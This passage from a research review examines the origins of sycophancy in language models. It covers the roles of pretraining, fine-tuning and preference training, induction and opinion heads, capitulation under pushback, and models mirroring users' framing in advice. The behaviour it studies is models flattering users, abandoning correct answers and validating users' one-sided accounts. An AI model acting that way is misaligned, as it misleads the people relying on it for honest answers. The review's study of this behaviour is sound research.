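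| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Every model's score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of its score after the preference stage. The preference stage raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. These results are strong evidence that preference training did not create most of the sycophancy in these models. They are also compatible with the amplification theorems, under which preference training can lower agreement when corrections earn more reward.

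The researchers conclude that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together establish most sycophancy, but results differ between tests on which of the two matters more. Supervised fine-tuning added 27 to 35 points on ELEPHANT, whereas the base models scored highest on SycEval. Those base scores may be too high, because SycEval counts every switch from a right answer to a wrong one, including switches that an unreliable model would have made without pressure. SmolLM3 had an intermediate stage of training between the base model and supervised fine-tuning. Its SycEval score was only 24.5% after that stage, and supervised fine-tuning more than doubled it.

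Late in training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raised OLMo 3's agreement with opinions the most, by 11.7 points, although this stage didn't reward approval. The preference stage raised it by 2.2 points.

The team also looked for the training data most associated with sycophancy. They computed a direction in each model's activity from pairs of answers that differed only in whether the chosen letter agreed with the user, then measured how strongly each training example activated it. Supervised and preference data scored about equally in two of the three models, and preference data scored higher in OLMo 3. But the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many supervised examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for every model came from the supervised stage. High-scoring texts often contained words like "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly reflect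 a warm tone. In all three models, the preferred replies in the preference data also scored higher on average than the rejected ones, as the approval-seeking account predicts.

Human approval could still have influenced the models through the supervised data. Developers generated much of it with larger commercial models that had already been through preference training. A small model that learns to imitate their replies can pick up their agreeableness before any preference training of its own. The benchmark results therefore show that a model can become sycophantic without being preference-trained itself, but they don't rule out human approval as the source.

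### How firmly a model held its answer

SycEval's scores depend on how often answers change. Yao and colleagues argue that such rates mix the strength of a suggestion's push, measured as before, with the size of the lead that the suggestion must overcome, which they call firmness.

Suppose a base model's logit for answer D is 1.5 higher than its logit for B, which makes D about 4.5 times as probable as B. After post-training, the gap is 4 logits, which makes D about 55 times as probable. A user then says "I think the answer is B", which shifts the gap toward B by 2 logits in the base model and by 3 in the post-trained model. B now leads by 0.5 in the base model, so its answer changes. D still leads by 1 in the post-trained model, so its answer stays the same. If we count changed answers, post-training has made the model less sycophantic, even though the user's opinion now shifts the logits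 50% more.

Real models show the first half of this pattern clearly. Yao and colleagues found that post-training made the typical lead 2 to 20 times larger, while accuracy on most datasets changed by only a few points. They then sorted the questions each model could answer into five groups by lead size. Within a model, the push varied between groups by at most a factor of two or three, while the lead grew several-fold. The post-trained models changed fewer answers than their base models mainly because their leads were larger.

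Every base model already responded to suggestions, as measured by push. A professor's suggestion had more influence than one from a stranger who was usually wrong, and strong wording had more than weak wording. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons on each of four datasets, for each of five pairs of a base model and its released descendant. The difference went in the same direction in both models in 196 of the 200 cases.

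But the differences between speakers were small in the base models. A claim from the unreliable stranger had about the same effect as a sentence that only mentioned the option, and a claim from the user or a professor added about one logit. Post-training raised that extra influence to between two and four logits in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it roughly unchanged in Llama.

This is consistent with each account explaining part of the effect. In the base models, much of the influence came from the mere appearance of a letter, as the copying account predicts. In three of the families, post-training added a larger effect that depends on the speaker, which token copying can't explain. But professors gained influence along with users, so the change looks more like greater trust in credible sources in general than a specific habit of pleasing the user.

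### Giving up an answer in conversation

The result was different when Yao and colleagues used content-free pushback, replying to a model's correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They could test only three base models this way because OLMo-2's base model stopped answering with a letter. These three mostly kept their answers, giving up at most 20% in every firmness group except Qwen2.5's two least firm, and almost none in the firmest group. Post-trained models gave up more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones.

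The tendency to back down was already present after supervised fine-tuning. In Tülu 3 it was strongest at that point, and preference training then weakened it. In OLMo-2 it grew at every stage. Its strength therefore depends on the training recipe, and learning to imitate an assistant is enough to produce it.

Naming an alternative had an even larger effect. The post-trained models changed between 12% and 52% of their correct answers when "I think the answer is B" came before the question, and between 61% and 100% when it came as a reply to the model's own answer. OLMo-2 changed all of its firmest answers at every stage of post-training. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the user's opinion as evidence would have changed loosely held answers more readily than firm ones, as Qwen2.5-Instruct did.

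Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, reached a different conclusion about where retreat comes from. They followed 741 checkpoints of 30 open models, 504 of them from pretraining. Each prompt contained a short moral story, such as one in which someone bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a dangerous nut allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable", so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. The user then disagreed, asked a question such as "Are you sure?" or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. They measured retreat as

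capitulation = average of [ P(verdict changes after pressure) − P(verdict changes after the neutral remark) ],

taken over the two starting verdicts. The neutral remark is an important control. At the end of OLMo-3 7B's first stage of pretraining, the verdict changed 46% of the time even after a neutral remark.

Most of the 30 models capitulated before post-training, but the behavior appeared at very different points. In OLMo-3 7B, capitulation to a stated opinion jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, when the developers added instruction data to the later part of pretraining. Retreat from a bare challenge rose about 2,000 steps later. K2-Horizon 3.7B already capitulated at its first published checkpoint. In Apertus 8B, capitulation stayed low throughout pretraining and rose from 0.10 to 0.27 during supervised fine-tuning. The median change from base model to final release was only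 0.11, with capitulation rising in some models and falling in others.

Several differences between the two studies could explain why they disagree about base models. Yao and colleagues challenged the model's own correct answers. Huang and Cai challenged planted verdicts, which the model might never have given itself, on moral questions where it may not have strongly favoured either verdict. Their questions also allowed only two verdicts, so "Are you sure?" implied the other one without naming it. Yao and colleagues found an exception to their result on a dataset with two options per question, where base models changed their answers more readily. The best-supported conclusion is that base models seldom abandon correct answers to four-option questions after a simple challenge, but do change planted verdicts when only one alternative exists.

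A base model may also have been trained on a good deal of assistant-style text, as OLMo-3 was. At that point OLMo-3 was still being trained to predict text, but some of the text now contained instructions and responses. If other assistants wrote part of such data, pretraining could give a model some of the effects of training for approval.

Huang and Cai then asked whether the same questions remained vulnerable through training. For each question, they measured how much pressure changed the verdict on the logit scale. They used an earlier checkpoint to predict the pattern in the released model and scored the prediction as

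I = 1 − (error when using the earlier model's responses with and without pressure) / (error when using only its responses without pressure).

A score of 0 means that the earlier model's response to pressure didn't help the prediction at all, and 1 means that it made the prediction perfect. For six released models that shared a base with at least one other model, the model's own preference-stage checkpoint scored between 0.85 and 0.98 on stated opinions about the moral stories, while the base model scored at most 0.15. On the peanut story, for instance, an opposing opinion raised the chance that Hermes-3 would change its verdict from 12% to 94%. For Meta's own instruction-tuned model, built on the same Llama base, the chance rose only from 49% to 60%.

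Post-training therefore largely determines which questions the model yields on, rather than only strengthening an inherited tendency. The base model's agreement may still have come from copying. In most models, the pattern of yielding across questions changed substantially even between neighbouring pretraining checkpoints. We would expect this if copying boosted agreement by a similar amount on every question, because only noise would then make one question seem more vulnerable than another.

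### Agreement and induction heads in early training

If agreement depends on copying circuits, it should begin when those circuits form. Huang and Cai cite an anonymous 2026 manuscript, *Learning to be fooled*, which tracked the effect of a suggested answer across 25 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. The model began to defer to the suggestion within a few billion tokens, a very small part of its pretraining.

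Induction heads form at about the same time, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied. The name-copying heads that Dahiya and Blondin found in Pythia also act this early. Pythia's preference for the repeated name peaked after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, or roughly 2 to 4 billion tokens, and the preference recurred in nine further training runs with a different random seed, data order or starting weights. Dahiya and Blondin did not test whether these were induction heads, but their results show that some copying from earlier text influences a model's output within the first few billion tokens.

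This match in timing gives the copying account some support, but it is weak evidence of a causal link because models learn many ways of using context in the same period. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) measured how often models denied having mental states under five framings of the prompt. Before training, OLMo's denial rates differed by 0.4 percentage points between framings. From the first billion tokens onwards, the difference stayed between 31.6 and 50.4 points. Deference to a suggested answer could have the same source as this general sensitivity to framing, with induction heads developing alongside it. A model must also learn to answer a question with lettered options by giving one of the letters, and the point at which it learns this could determine when deference becomes measurable.

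To test whether induction heads cause deference, researchers could disable them in the first checkpoint that defers to suggestions and see whether the deference disappears. They could also delay the formation of induction heads in a new training run. If deference still appeared at the same point in training, it would not depend on induction heads.

Changes later in training show that induction heads aren't sufficient for every kind of agreement. Apertus's capitulation rose only after 15 trillion tokens of training, and OLMo-3's rose only when instruction data was added. Ordinary induction heads would have formed long before either change. When OLMo-3's capitulation jumped, its tendency to follow an opinion stated with the question, before any verdict, hardly changed. So the new data mainly affected how the model responded to disagreement in a conversation.

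### Opinion heads before and after post-training

Chen and colleagues looked for their opinion heads in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. The base and instruction-tuned models have the same architecture, so they could compare each head directly with its counterpart. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in both models, and effects across all the early heads correlated at 0.68. At least some of this part of the circuit therefore existed before post-training.

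But post-training had strengthened the effects of the early heads. The ten early heads with the largest effects in the instruction-tuned model had an average effect of 0.116 in that model and 0.051 in the base model. The answer-selection heads hardly changed. Nine of the top ten were the same in both models, the correlation between the models was 0.96, and the average effects were 0.118 and 0.117.

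Picking the ten strongest heads in the instruction-tuned model exaggerates the difference, because some of them will have made the list partly by chance. A calculation that uses all the early heads avoids this problem. When Chen and colleagues fitted a line predicting each head's effect in the instruction-tuned model from its effect in the base model, the slope was 1.33. For a fitted line of this kind,

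slope = correlation × (spread of effects after post-training / spread before),

so the spread grew by a factor of 1.33 / 0.68, or about 2. For the late heads, the factor is 1.01 / 0.96, or about 1.05. Both methods therefore suggest that the early heads' effects roughly doubled.

These effects are shares of the total shift towards the suggested answer, so a doubled share doesn't mean that the model agrees twice as much. In the base model, other mechanisms, most obviously ordinary induction, could have carried more of the suggestion's influence. Chen and colleagues avoided the wording "I believe" in this comparison because a base model has no fixed convention about who "I" refers to. Instead, they inserted "The answer is (B)." before a prompt that ended with "The answer is (", which is the kind of repetition that an induction head completes.

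Both models received this wording, so the wording alone can't explain why the early heads became more important. But it makes it harder to tell what the heads were doing in the base model. They might already have carried a pointer to the favoured option, or they might have contributed to literal copying and acquired their broader function later. A comparison using described answers would help distinguish these possibilities. The models also differed in format, since only the instruction-tuned model used the chat format.

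Contextual entrainment seems to change in the opposite direction. Liu and Chu found that misleading text reduced accuracy less after instruction tuning, both in the Llama models described earlier and in the two other families they compared. The average loss of accuracy fell from 25.5 to 15.3 points in one of those families and from 13.5 to 4.5 points in the other. If post-training strengthens the opinion heads while weakening entrainment, the two are unlikely to be the same mechanism.

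But the firmness confound weakens this contrast. Post-training widens the correct answer's lead, so an instruction-tuned model could lose less accuracy even if entrainment raised the distracting answer's logit as much as before. Liu and Chu's measure of how much more probable a repeated sentence becomes would be better than accuracy for comparing the two stages.

### What assistant training adds

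In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested whether post-training changes the heads or the information that reaches them. They used four kinds of hint towards a wrong answer: a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and an example that gave the same question a wrong label. In three models, restoring the outputs of the same eight heads undid 69% to 92% of the changed answers across all four kinds. Restoring the outputs of eight random heads undid at most 8%.

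Only one of these hints expresses a user's opinion, but the others work through largely the same heads, which is evidence for a general mechanism that routes information from the prompt. In Llama and OLMo, the strongest of these heads are in the same positions as the answer-selection heads that Sun and colleagues found, so the part of the process that the hints share is probably the final choice of an answer.

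Gupta and colleagues then copied the base model's query and output weights for these heads into the post-trained model. The post-trained model followed hints about as often as before, so those weights don't account for the difference between the two models. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that the answer-selection heads hardly changed.

When the team gave both the base and post-trained models plain text, the base models often followed hints. Post-training lowered the rate in four of the six families and raised it in one. These results conflict with the team's earlier conclusion that base models "barely cave" to hints and that alignment tuning creates the susceptibility. Chat format made a fair comparison difficult because four of the six base models could hardly answer questions in it, which left few correct answers for a hint to change.

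The next experiment shows that a little training is enough to bring the behaviour into chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama's base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no hints. In chat format, the fine-tuned model followed hints at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 supervised examples. Fine-tuning on 200 examples of code had nearly the same effect. The fine-tuned models could still answer fewer of the questions on their own, which may have made them easier to sway. But nobody had rewarded them for agreeing or selected the examples to show agreement.

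Conversation could produce part of this effect without any training. When the team placed eight ordinary turns of dialogue before each question, the base model gave up 46% of the answers it otherwise got right. When they presented the same text as questions and answers without the chat roles, it gave up none. The broadest version of the copying account, in which the model recognises a type of conversation and continues in the same way, predicts something like this. But the base model may have learned how assistants behave from transcripts of assistants trained to be agreeable.

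Later training could still change how strongly the model responded to a hint. Gupta and colleagues compared checkpoints from before and after the final stage of reinforcement learning in Tülu 3 and OLMo-2. In 12 of 13 comparisons, a hint raised the probability of the wrong option more after this stage than before it. The reward in this stage came from automatic checks of the answers, so human raters' preference for flattery can't directly explain the increase. The hint's effect also varied between training recipes. Meta's instruction-tuned Llama was clearly less susceptible than the final Tülu 3 model, although both started from the same base model.

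To find where the change occurred, the researchers swapped the two checkpoints' attention patterns on the same prompt in only six middle layers (layers 10 to 15 in Tülu 3). This moved the effect of a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. Chen and colleagues found that a user's opinion reaches the end of the prompt at about layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which shares Tülu 3's base model. Both studies suggest that post-training acts mainly on the layers that carry a suggestion to the end of the prompt, before the answer-selection heads use it. However, the swap changed every attention head in those layers, so it can't show that the opinion heads were responsible.

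The evidence for this circuit comes mostly from multiple-choice questions. Gupta and colleagues found that the circuit had only a modest role when models wrote their answers freely.

### When behaviour changes but the heads remain

Post-training can also reduce sycophancy without removing the heads involved. Pandey compared Meta's Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base weights but newer post-training. Agreement with false beliefs fell from 39% to 3.5%. In the older model, 57 of the 72 heads that responded most strongly to a user's false belief were also among the top 72 for detecting false statements in general. In the newer model, the overlap was 51 heads.

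These figures measure the overlap between two tasks within each model, so they don't directly show that both models used the same heads, although the common base makes this likely. The heads also seem to carry a signal that a claim is false, so their survival can't show that a mechanism for agreeing survived.

Pandey concludes that the newer training weakened the path to agreement and left error detection intact. The ablation results suggest a different emphasis, because removing the direction associated with false beliefs raised agreement by 10.5 percentage points in the older model and by 27 points in the newer one. We can convert the agreement rates to log-odds and use the earlier formula, a − t, to separate the tendency to agree from the restraint.

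| | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in the intact model (%) | 39 | 3.5 |
| Agreement with the direction removed (%) | 49.5 | 30.5 |
| Tendency to agree, a | −0.02 | −0.82 |
| Restraint from the error signal, t | 0.43 | 2.49 |

On these figures, the log-odds of agreement fell by about 2.9. Stronger restraint accounts for about 2.1 of that and a weaker tendency to agree for 0.8, so the new training seems to have worked mostly by giving the error signal more influence over the answer. The exact split is uncertain because this calculation treats each rate as the probability on a typical question and assumes that removing the direction removes only the signal.

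Training can also increase sycophancy. Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral-7B with added preference training, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as the original. But the correlation between heads' importance for the two tasks barely changed, from 0.846 to 0.848.

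## Mirroring of stance, framing and wording in open-ended conversation

Most of the circuits described so far come from studies that use multiple-choice questions. In conversation, people more often ask for advice or an explanation, and a model can mirror them by repeating their wording, accepting their premises or endorsing their opinions.

Suppose a user writes, "My sister is being manipulative about the wedding budget. I think I'm right to stop speaking to her." The model repeats the user's wording if its reply uses "manipulative". It accepts the premise if it explains how to handle manipulative relatives without asking what the sister did. It endorses the opinion if it tells the user that breaking off contact is justified. A reply can do one of these without the others. For example, "You call her manipulative, but she may just be worried about money" repeats the word but questions the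 premise.

### Words and grammar

People in conversation tend to adopt each other's vocabulary and sentence structure, which linguists call convergence. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured it in real ChatGPT conversations from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For a speaker A, a replying speaker B and a feature t, such as a particular noun,

convergence of B to A = P(B uses t | A has just used t) − P(B uses t).

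In English, ChatGPT scored 0.44 for convergence on common nouns, compared with 0.14 for its users and 0.10 to 0.13 for speakers in two collections of conversations between people. ChatGPT also converged more than its users in the seven other languages tested.

Part of this gap probably comes from length. The ChatGPT conversations contain about ten times as many tokens as the technical support chats used for comparison, although both average six turns, and a long answer about a file will almost certainly include the word "file". *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) found a similar problem in reference games, where one player describes an item so that another can identify it. The models' turns were about eight times as long as people's, so nearly every turn shared some expression with the partner's. The study attributes the overlap to verbosity and the models' common training rather than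 adaptation.

In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had sixteen Llama and Gemma models, including base models, take over one speaker's turns in existing dialogues, with replies limited to 40 tokens. They compared the replies with what the person had actually said at the same points. In 79% of comparisons, the models reused significantly more words from the previous turn than people did. Base models generally converged more than their instruction-tuned versions, so training on approval can't be the main source of this behaviour. The exception was names, which tuned models repeated more than people did, while base models stayed closer to the human rate. They suspect that convergence comes from pretraining on complete documents, often by a single author, which teaches a model to keep its style consistent with the text so far.

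Their data are also evidence against a mechanism that ignores who is speaking. On most measures, a model's first turn was more like the earlier turns of the person it was replacing than like those of the other speaker. Human replies had the same pattern.

Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, used a parser to break some of these replies and the turns before them into grammatical rules, such as a noun phrase made of an article and a noun, then counted how many of the previous turn's rules reappeared in the reply. Tuned models reused 19% to 26% of the rules, and base models reused 14% to 17%. But tuned models also overlapped more with turns from unrelated conversations, because their replies contained more grammatical structure. When Eberstadt held the amount of structure constant, tuned models' odds of reusing a rule were about 40% lower than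 those of base models.

In all eight pairs of base and post-trained models, the post-trained model's replies were closer in meaning to the previous turn than the base model's, while similarity of vocabulary rose in four pairs and fell in four. So post-training may make replies more responsive to what the user said without making models copy more of the user's words. Eberstadt did not compare the replies' meaning with that of unrelated turns, so staying on topic could also explain the result.

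There is little evidence that a model's language grows more like the user's as a conversation continues. Blevins found no consistent trend over turns. *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that people's sentences became more similar in complexity over a conversation, but that people and models did not converge significantly on any single measure. *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (Kandra, Demberg and Koller, 2025) found that syntax did become more similar when two models talked to each other.

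### An opinion on a different question

Liu and Chu tested whether an opinion on one subject changes a model's opinion on another. They used 135 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political attitudes, and had GPT-5.4 write a supporting and an opposing statement for each. They put opinions from five of the questions in the prompts and used the other 130 as test questions. In one example, the prompt contains a first-person statement about preferring neighbours who aren't immigrants, followed by "How important is family in your life?"

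The models wrote free-form answers, and a program classified each answer as supporting or opposing according to which prepared statement it resembled more. The table gives the percentage of answers that took the same side as the model's answer to the question alone, averaged over six models.

| Text before the question | Original answer was supporting | Original answer was opposing |
|---|---|---|
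| A supporting statement on another question | 82.1 | 54.9 |
| An opposing statement on another question | 73.4 | 63.6 |
| The model's own earlier answer | 94.4 | 79.1 |

Consistency was lowest when the added opinion and the model's own answer were on opposite sides, probably because a supporting statement makes supporting answers more likely in general and an opposing statement makes opposing answers more likely. The effect is fairly small. In both columns, a conflicting statement lowered consistency by 8.7 points more than a matching one did. Many answers changed sides even after a matching statement, so much of the inconsistency may come from general disturbance or classification errors.

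The added statement has no named speaker either. A model might treat both answers as coming from the same survey respondent and infer that person's view on family from their view on neighbours. That would be copying only in the broadest sense of continuing a pattern.

Liu and Chu report that instruction tuning lowered average consistency in Gemma and raised it in Llama and Mistral. The results are more uniform if we separate them by what the prompt contained. Tuning raised consistency in 11 of 12 comparisons when the prompt contained an opinion on another question, but lowered it in five of six when the prompt contained the model's own earlier answer. In the second case, consistency for Gemma's opposing answers fell from 87.1% to 52.8%. Copying preserves the answer in that condition, so the drop suggests that the tuned models copied less. Both results fit the earlier evidence that tuning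 makes models less susceptible to entrainment, although firmer opinions could also explain the increase in consistency.

The same experiment suggests that the topic and style of a text influence larger models more. As Qwen3 grew from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the boost to an exact repetition of the added opinion shrank. But the boost that a supporting statement gave to a supporting answer on the new question grew from 0.06 to 0.27 on the log scale, or from about 6% to 31% per token. Sentences that neither appeared in the prompt nor answered the question, such as the opposite view on the first subject, also got a larger boost in larger models. That view shares the added text's topic and style but not its stance, which supports Liu and Chu's interpretation. Exact repetition still got by far the largest boost at 32 billion parameters, with each token becoming about 28 times as probable.

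### Accepting the user's account

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared replies from 11 models with human replies to the same 3,027 requests for advice. GPT-4o graded them, and the table shows the percentage of replies with each feature.

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or perspective | 72 | 22 |
| Avoids direct guidance | 84 | 21 |
| Accepts the user's framing | 88 | 60 |

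The gap between models and people is smallest for framing because people also usually accept a question's premise. In a separate set of 3,777 statements with questionable assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", the models left the assumption unchallenged 86% of the time.

Validation is harder to interpret, because a warm reply can still give sound advice. *FIGS* (2026), a newer benchmark, criticises ELEPHANT for counting warmth as sycophancy. In one FIGS test, the validation grader flagged two contrasting replies, and only the framing grader distinguished them.

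Cheng and colleagues also looked for these features in preference data. Among replies to advice queries from three datasets, 38% of the preferred replies were validating, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. For indirectness, the figures were 58% and 54%. But preferred and rejected replies did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing (18% and 19%), and Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset showed no significant difference in this either. Preference training on such data could therefore make models more validating, but it would provide little reward for accepting more premises.

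Copying content seems a better explanation for accepting premises, since a reply that builds on the user's description tends to keep its assumptions. But copying circuits that form in pretraining can't fully explain the ELEPHANT results. In the training-stage comparisons, scores rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning, so imitating assistants' replies must contribute a good deal.

Sycophancy also varies with the subject of the conversation. Anthropic used an automatic classifier on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance (quoted in Willison, 2026). The classifier detected sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

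### The same conflict told from each side

Cheng and colleagues tested whether models endorse whichever side the user takes. They took 1,591 Reddit posts about conflicts in which commenters had judged the poster not at fault, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's side. The 11 models then judged the narrator of each version. On average, they found neither narrator at fault in 48% of the pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 68% for Llama-3-8B.

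*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls siding with both people the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because it requires inconsistent moral judgements. But the models could only say that the narrator was or wasn't at fault, so a model that blamed neither person had to clear both. A generally lenient model would also clear both people in many pairs. If it cleared 69% of narrators at random, it would clear both in 0.69², or 48%, of pairs. The retold stories may also have left out facts that made the narrator look bad.

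If the model copies tokens, the copying account predicts no advantage for either version, because the stories generally don't contain a verdict. If it copies content, it should side with each narrator in turn, because each story supplies that person's descriptions and reasons. The approval-seeking account also predicts siding with both narrators, but the two accounts differ when the narrator is not the user. Copying content should then still favour the person whose side the story tells, while a tendency to please the user should have much less effect.

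Cheng and colleagues ran a similar test by rewriting the prompts in the third person. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a model treated both sides the same way.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared both, first person | 40 | 68 | 67 |
| Cleared both, third person | 35 | 64 | 68 |
| Validated both, first person | 69 | 64 | 57 |
| Validated both, third person | 29 | 23 | 4 |

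The verdicts hardly changed, which suggests that they depend more on how the story is told, or on general leniency, than on whether the narrator is the user. This is some of the best evidence for content copying in open-ended advice. Validation fell sharply, but comforting someone makes less sense when they aren't in the conversation. Results for framing were inconsistent. Models accepted both sides' framing much less often in these pairs, but slightly more often in posts where the forum had blamed the author.

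A stricter test would give the model both people's accounts in one prompt and change only which of them is the user. The model would have the same information each time, so any change in the verdict would come from the user's identity.

### Statements and questions

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled experiments at the UK AI Security Institute that compared how models respond to the same idea raised as a statement or a question. Models were substantially more sycophantic when the user's message wasn't a question, and sycophancy rose steadily with the certainty the user expressed. It was also higher when the message used "I" than when it described the user in the third person. Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers* reports that the study used 440 prompt variations on models including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude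 Sonnet 4.5. Turning statements into questions reduced agreement by 24%.

Token copying doesn't predict this difference. "My brother is selfish for missing the party" and "Is my brother selfish for missing the party?" contain the same words, so entrainment should make "selfish" about equally likely in either reply. The difference could come from weighing evidence rather than seeking approval, since a confident statement usually gives a listener more evidence than a question. The effect of "I" is harder to justify as a response to evidence, though Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in models that appear to be base models.

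The models named in the report on this study are all fully trained assistants, so the results don't show when in training the effect appeared. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a study of a related effect, in which Tjuatja and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback were less sensitive than base models to survey items phrased in terms of agreement. Preference training therefore doesn't strengthen every effect of wording.

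### Long conversations and stored profiles

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students each hold one continuous conversation with GPT-4.1 Mini over two weeks. The conversations averaged 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens. The team then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

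Before the request for advice, the models received either no context, the student's conversation, a memory profile extracted from that conversation, or unrelated conversations generated by ChatGPT. The unrelated conversations are a useful control because they contained nothing about the student. The table gives results for the three models with the most complete figures.

| | Sycophantic replies with no context (%) | Change with unrelated conversations (points) | Change with the user's conversation (points) | Change with the memory profile (points) |
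|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73 | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +15 | +25 | Not significant |

For GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini, unrelated conversations had nearly as much effect as the user's own, so most of that increase can't come from mirroring the user. Llama's figures are less reliable because some long contexts made it produce gibberish, which led the team to exclude more than half of the unrelated conversations.

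Memory profiles raised sycophancy much more than the full conversation did in both Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4. In Claude Sonnet 4, the increase was 33 points with the profile and 2 with the conversation. A profile contains less of the user's wording than the conversation does, so copying words is an unlikely explanation. The profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may have caused much of the increase. Giving models another student's profile with the same instruction would help separate the effect of the instruction from that of the profile's content. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either the user's conversation or the profile.

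Mirroring of political views followed a different pattern. It was stronger when the model could infer those views accurately. Jain and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to explain a policy on each of ten political topics, and the students rated how close each explanation was to their own views on a four-point scale. Adding a student's conversation made no significant difference overall. But ratings were about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.24 higher for GPT-4.1 Mini when the model inferred the student's views very accurately than when it didn't infer them at all.

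The request for an explanation contained no opinion to copy, so a model may have inferred the student's politics and adjusted its answer. But students whose views were easy to infer had probably written more about politics. The topic and style of their conversations could have influenced the explanations, as in the survey experiment, without the model inferring what the student wanted to hear.

### Which kinds of mirroring have a known circuit

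Repeated wording is the form of mirroring best explained at the circuit level, by induction heads, concept induction heads and entrainment heads. But researchers identified these heads in controlled prompts and haven't shown how much of the convergence in ordinary conversations they produce. The studies described here provide only behavioural evidence that models reuse grammatical structures with different words.

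The evidence from inside models is weaker for opinions. Liu and Chu selected and tested their entrainment heads on factual statements, so it is unknown whether the same heads cause the changes in survey answers. Baez and colleagues found steering directions for opinions, but these directions don't show which heads carry them. Pandey's ablations had little consistent effect on contested opinions.

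The evidence on accepting premises, telling each side of a conflict that it is not at fault, and responding to user profiles is entirely behavioural. Cheng and colleagues leave the internal mechanisms of social sycophancy to future work. Researchers could start by switching off the shared entrainment heads while a model gives advice, then separately measuring repeated words, accepted premises and verdicts in the user's favour. If this reduced repeated words more than switching off random heads did, but did not do the same for the other two behaviours, those two would need a different explanation.

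## What each explanation implies for reducing sycophancy

If copying produces most agreement, developers should weaken or redirect the attention heads that copy. If training on approval produces it, they should change what that training rewards. Trying either remedy also tests the explanation behind it, but success does not prove that explanation, because a remedy can offset the effects of a cause it leaves in place.

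Under the reweighting formula for preference training, a penalty on agreement multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply by e^(−β · penalty), whatever caused the agreement. Suppose a model sides with false claims 20% of the time purely through copying, and raters have no preference for agreement. With β at 4, a penalty of 1 would cut that rate to about 0.5%, even though reward had not caused the problem.

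A remedy's success in reducing sycophancy is better evidence about the cause if changes of the same size elsewhere in the model don't reduce it. The evidence is also better if the remedy reduces only the forms of sycophancy that its explanation covers.

### Switching off heads that copy

If copying explains sycophancy, the most direct remedy is to switch off the entrainment heads permanently. Liu and Chu switched off the heads shared across question types in six models, then let the models answer freely. When a true but irrelevant statement came before the question, accuracy rose in five of the six models, by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points, and the average rose from 60.7% to 64.5%. Without added text, average accuracy fell by 2.3 points, compared with 4.1 points when they switched off random heads instead.

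Given those averages, masking improves overall accuracy only if more than about 38% of prompts contain distracting text. The tradeoff is better for instruction-tuned models, which lost almost no accuracy. Instruction-tuned Llama answered 82.8% of questions correctly without the added statement and 77.7% with it. Masking raised its accuracy with the statement to 82.2%.

Reducing entrainment doesn't always restore accuracy. In the base version of Gemma, masking roughly halved entrainment, but accuracy with the added statement rose only from 7.8% to 9.3%, far below the 61.5% the model reached without the statement. Heavier masking, which used sets of heads chosen separately for each type of question, removed nearly all entrainment across the six models. Yet accuracy with added text rose by only 1.4 points, and accuracy without it fell by 6.8 points, so the heads that make a model repeat its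 prompt evidently have other functions too. None of these prompts contained a user's opinion, so the effect of masking on sycophancy itself is still unknown.

Chen and colleagues found opinion heads, and ablating them targets sycophancy more directly. Patching those heads worked better than zeroing them, but it is impractical because it requires the model's activations from a run on the same question without the opinion, and a developer who has that run can use its answer instead.

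Ablation can also increase sycophancy if researchers misjudge what a head does. Pandey selected heads that responded to users' false beliefs, and zeroing those heads in Gemma-2-2B nearly tripled agreement because they had been reducing it.

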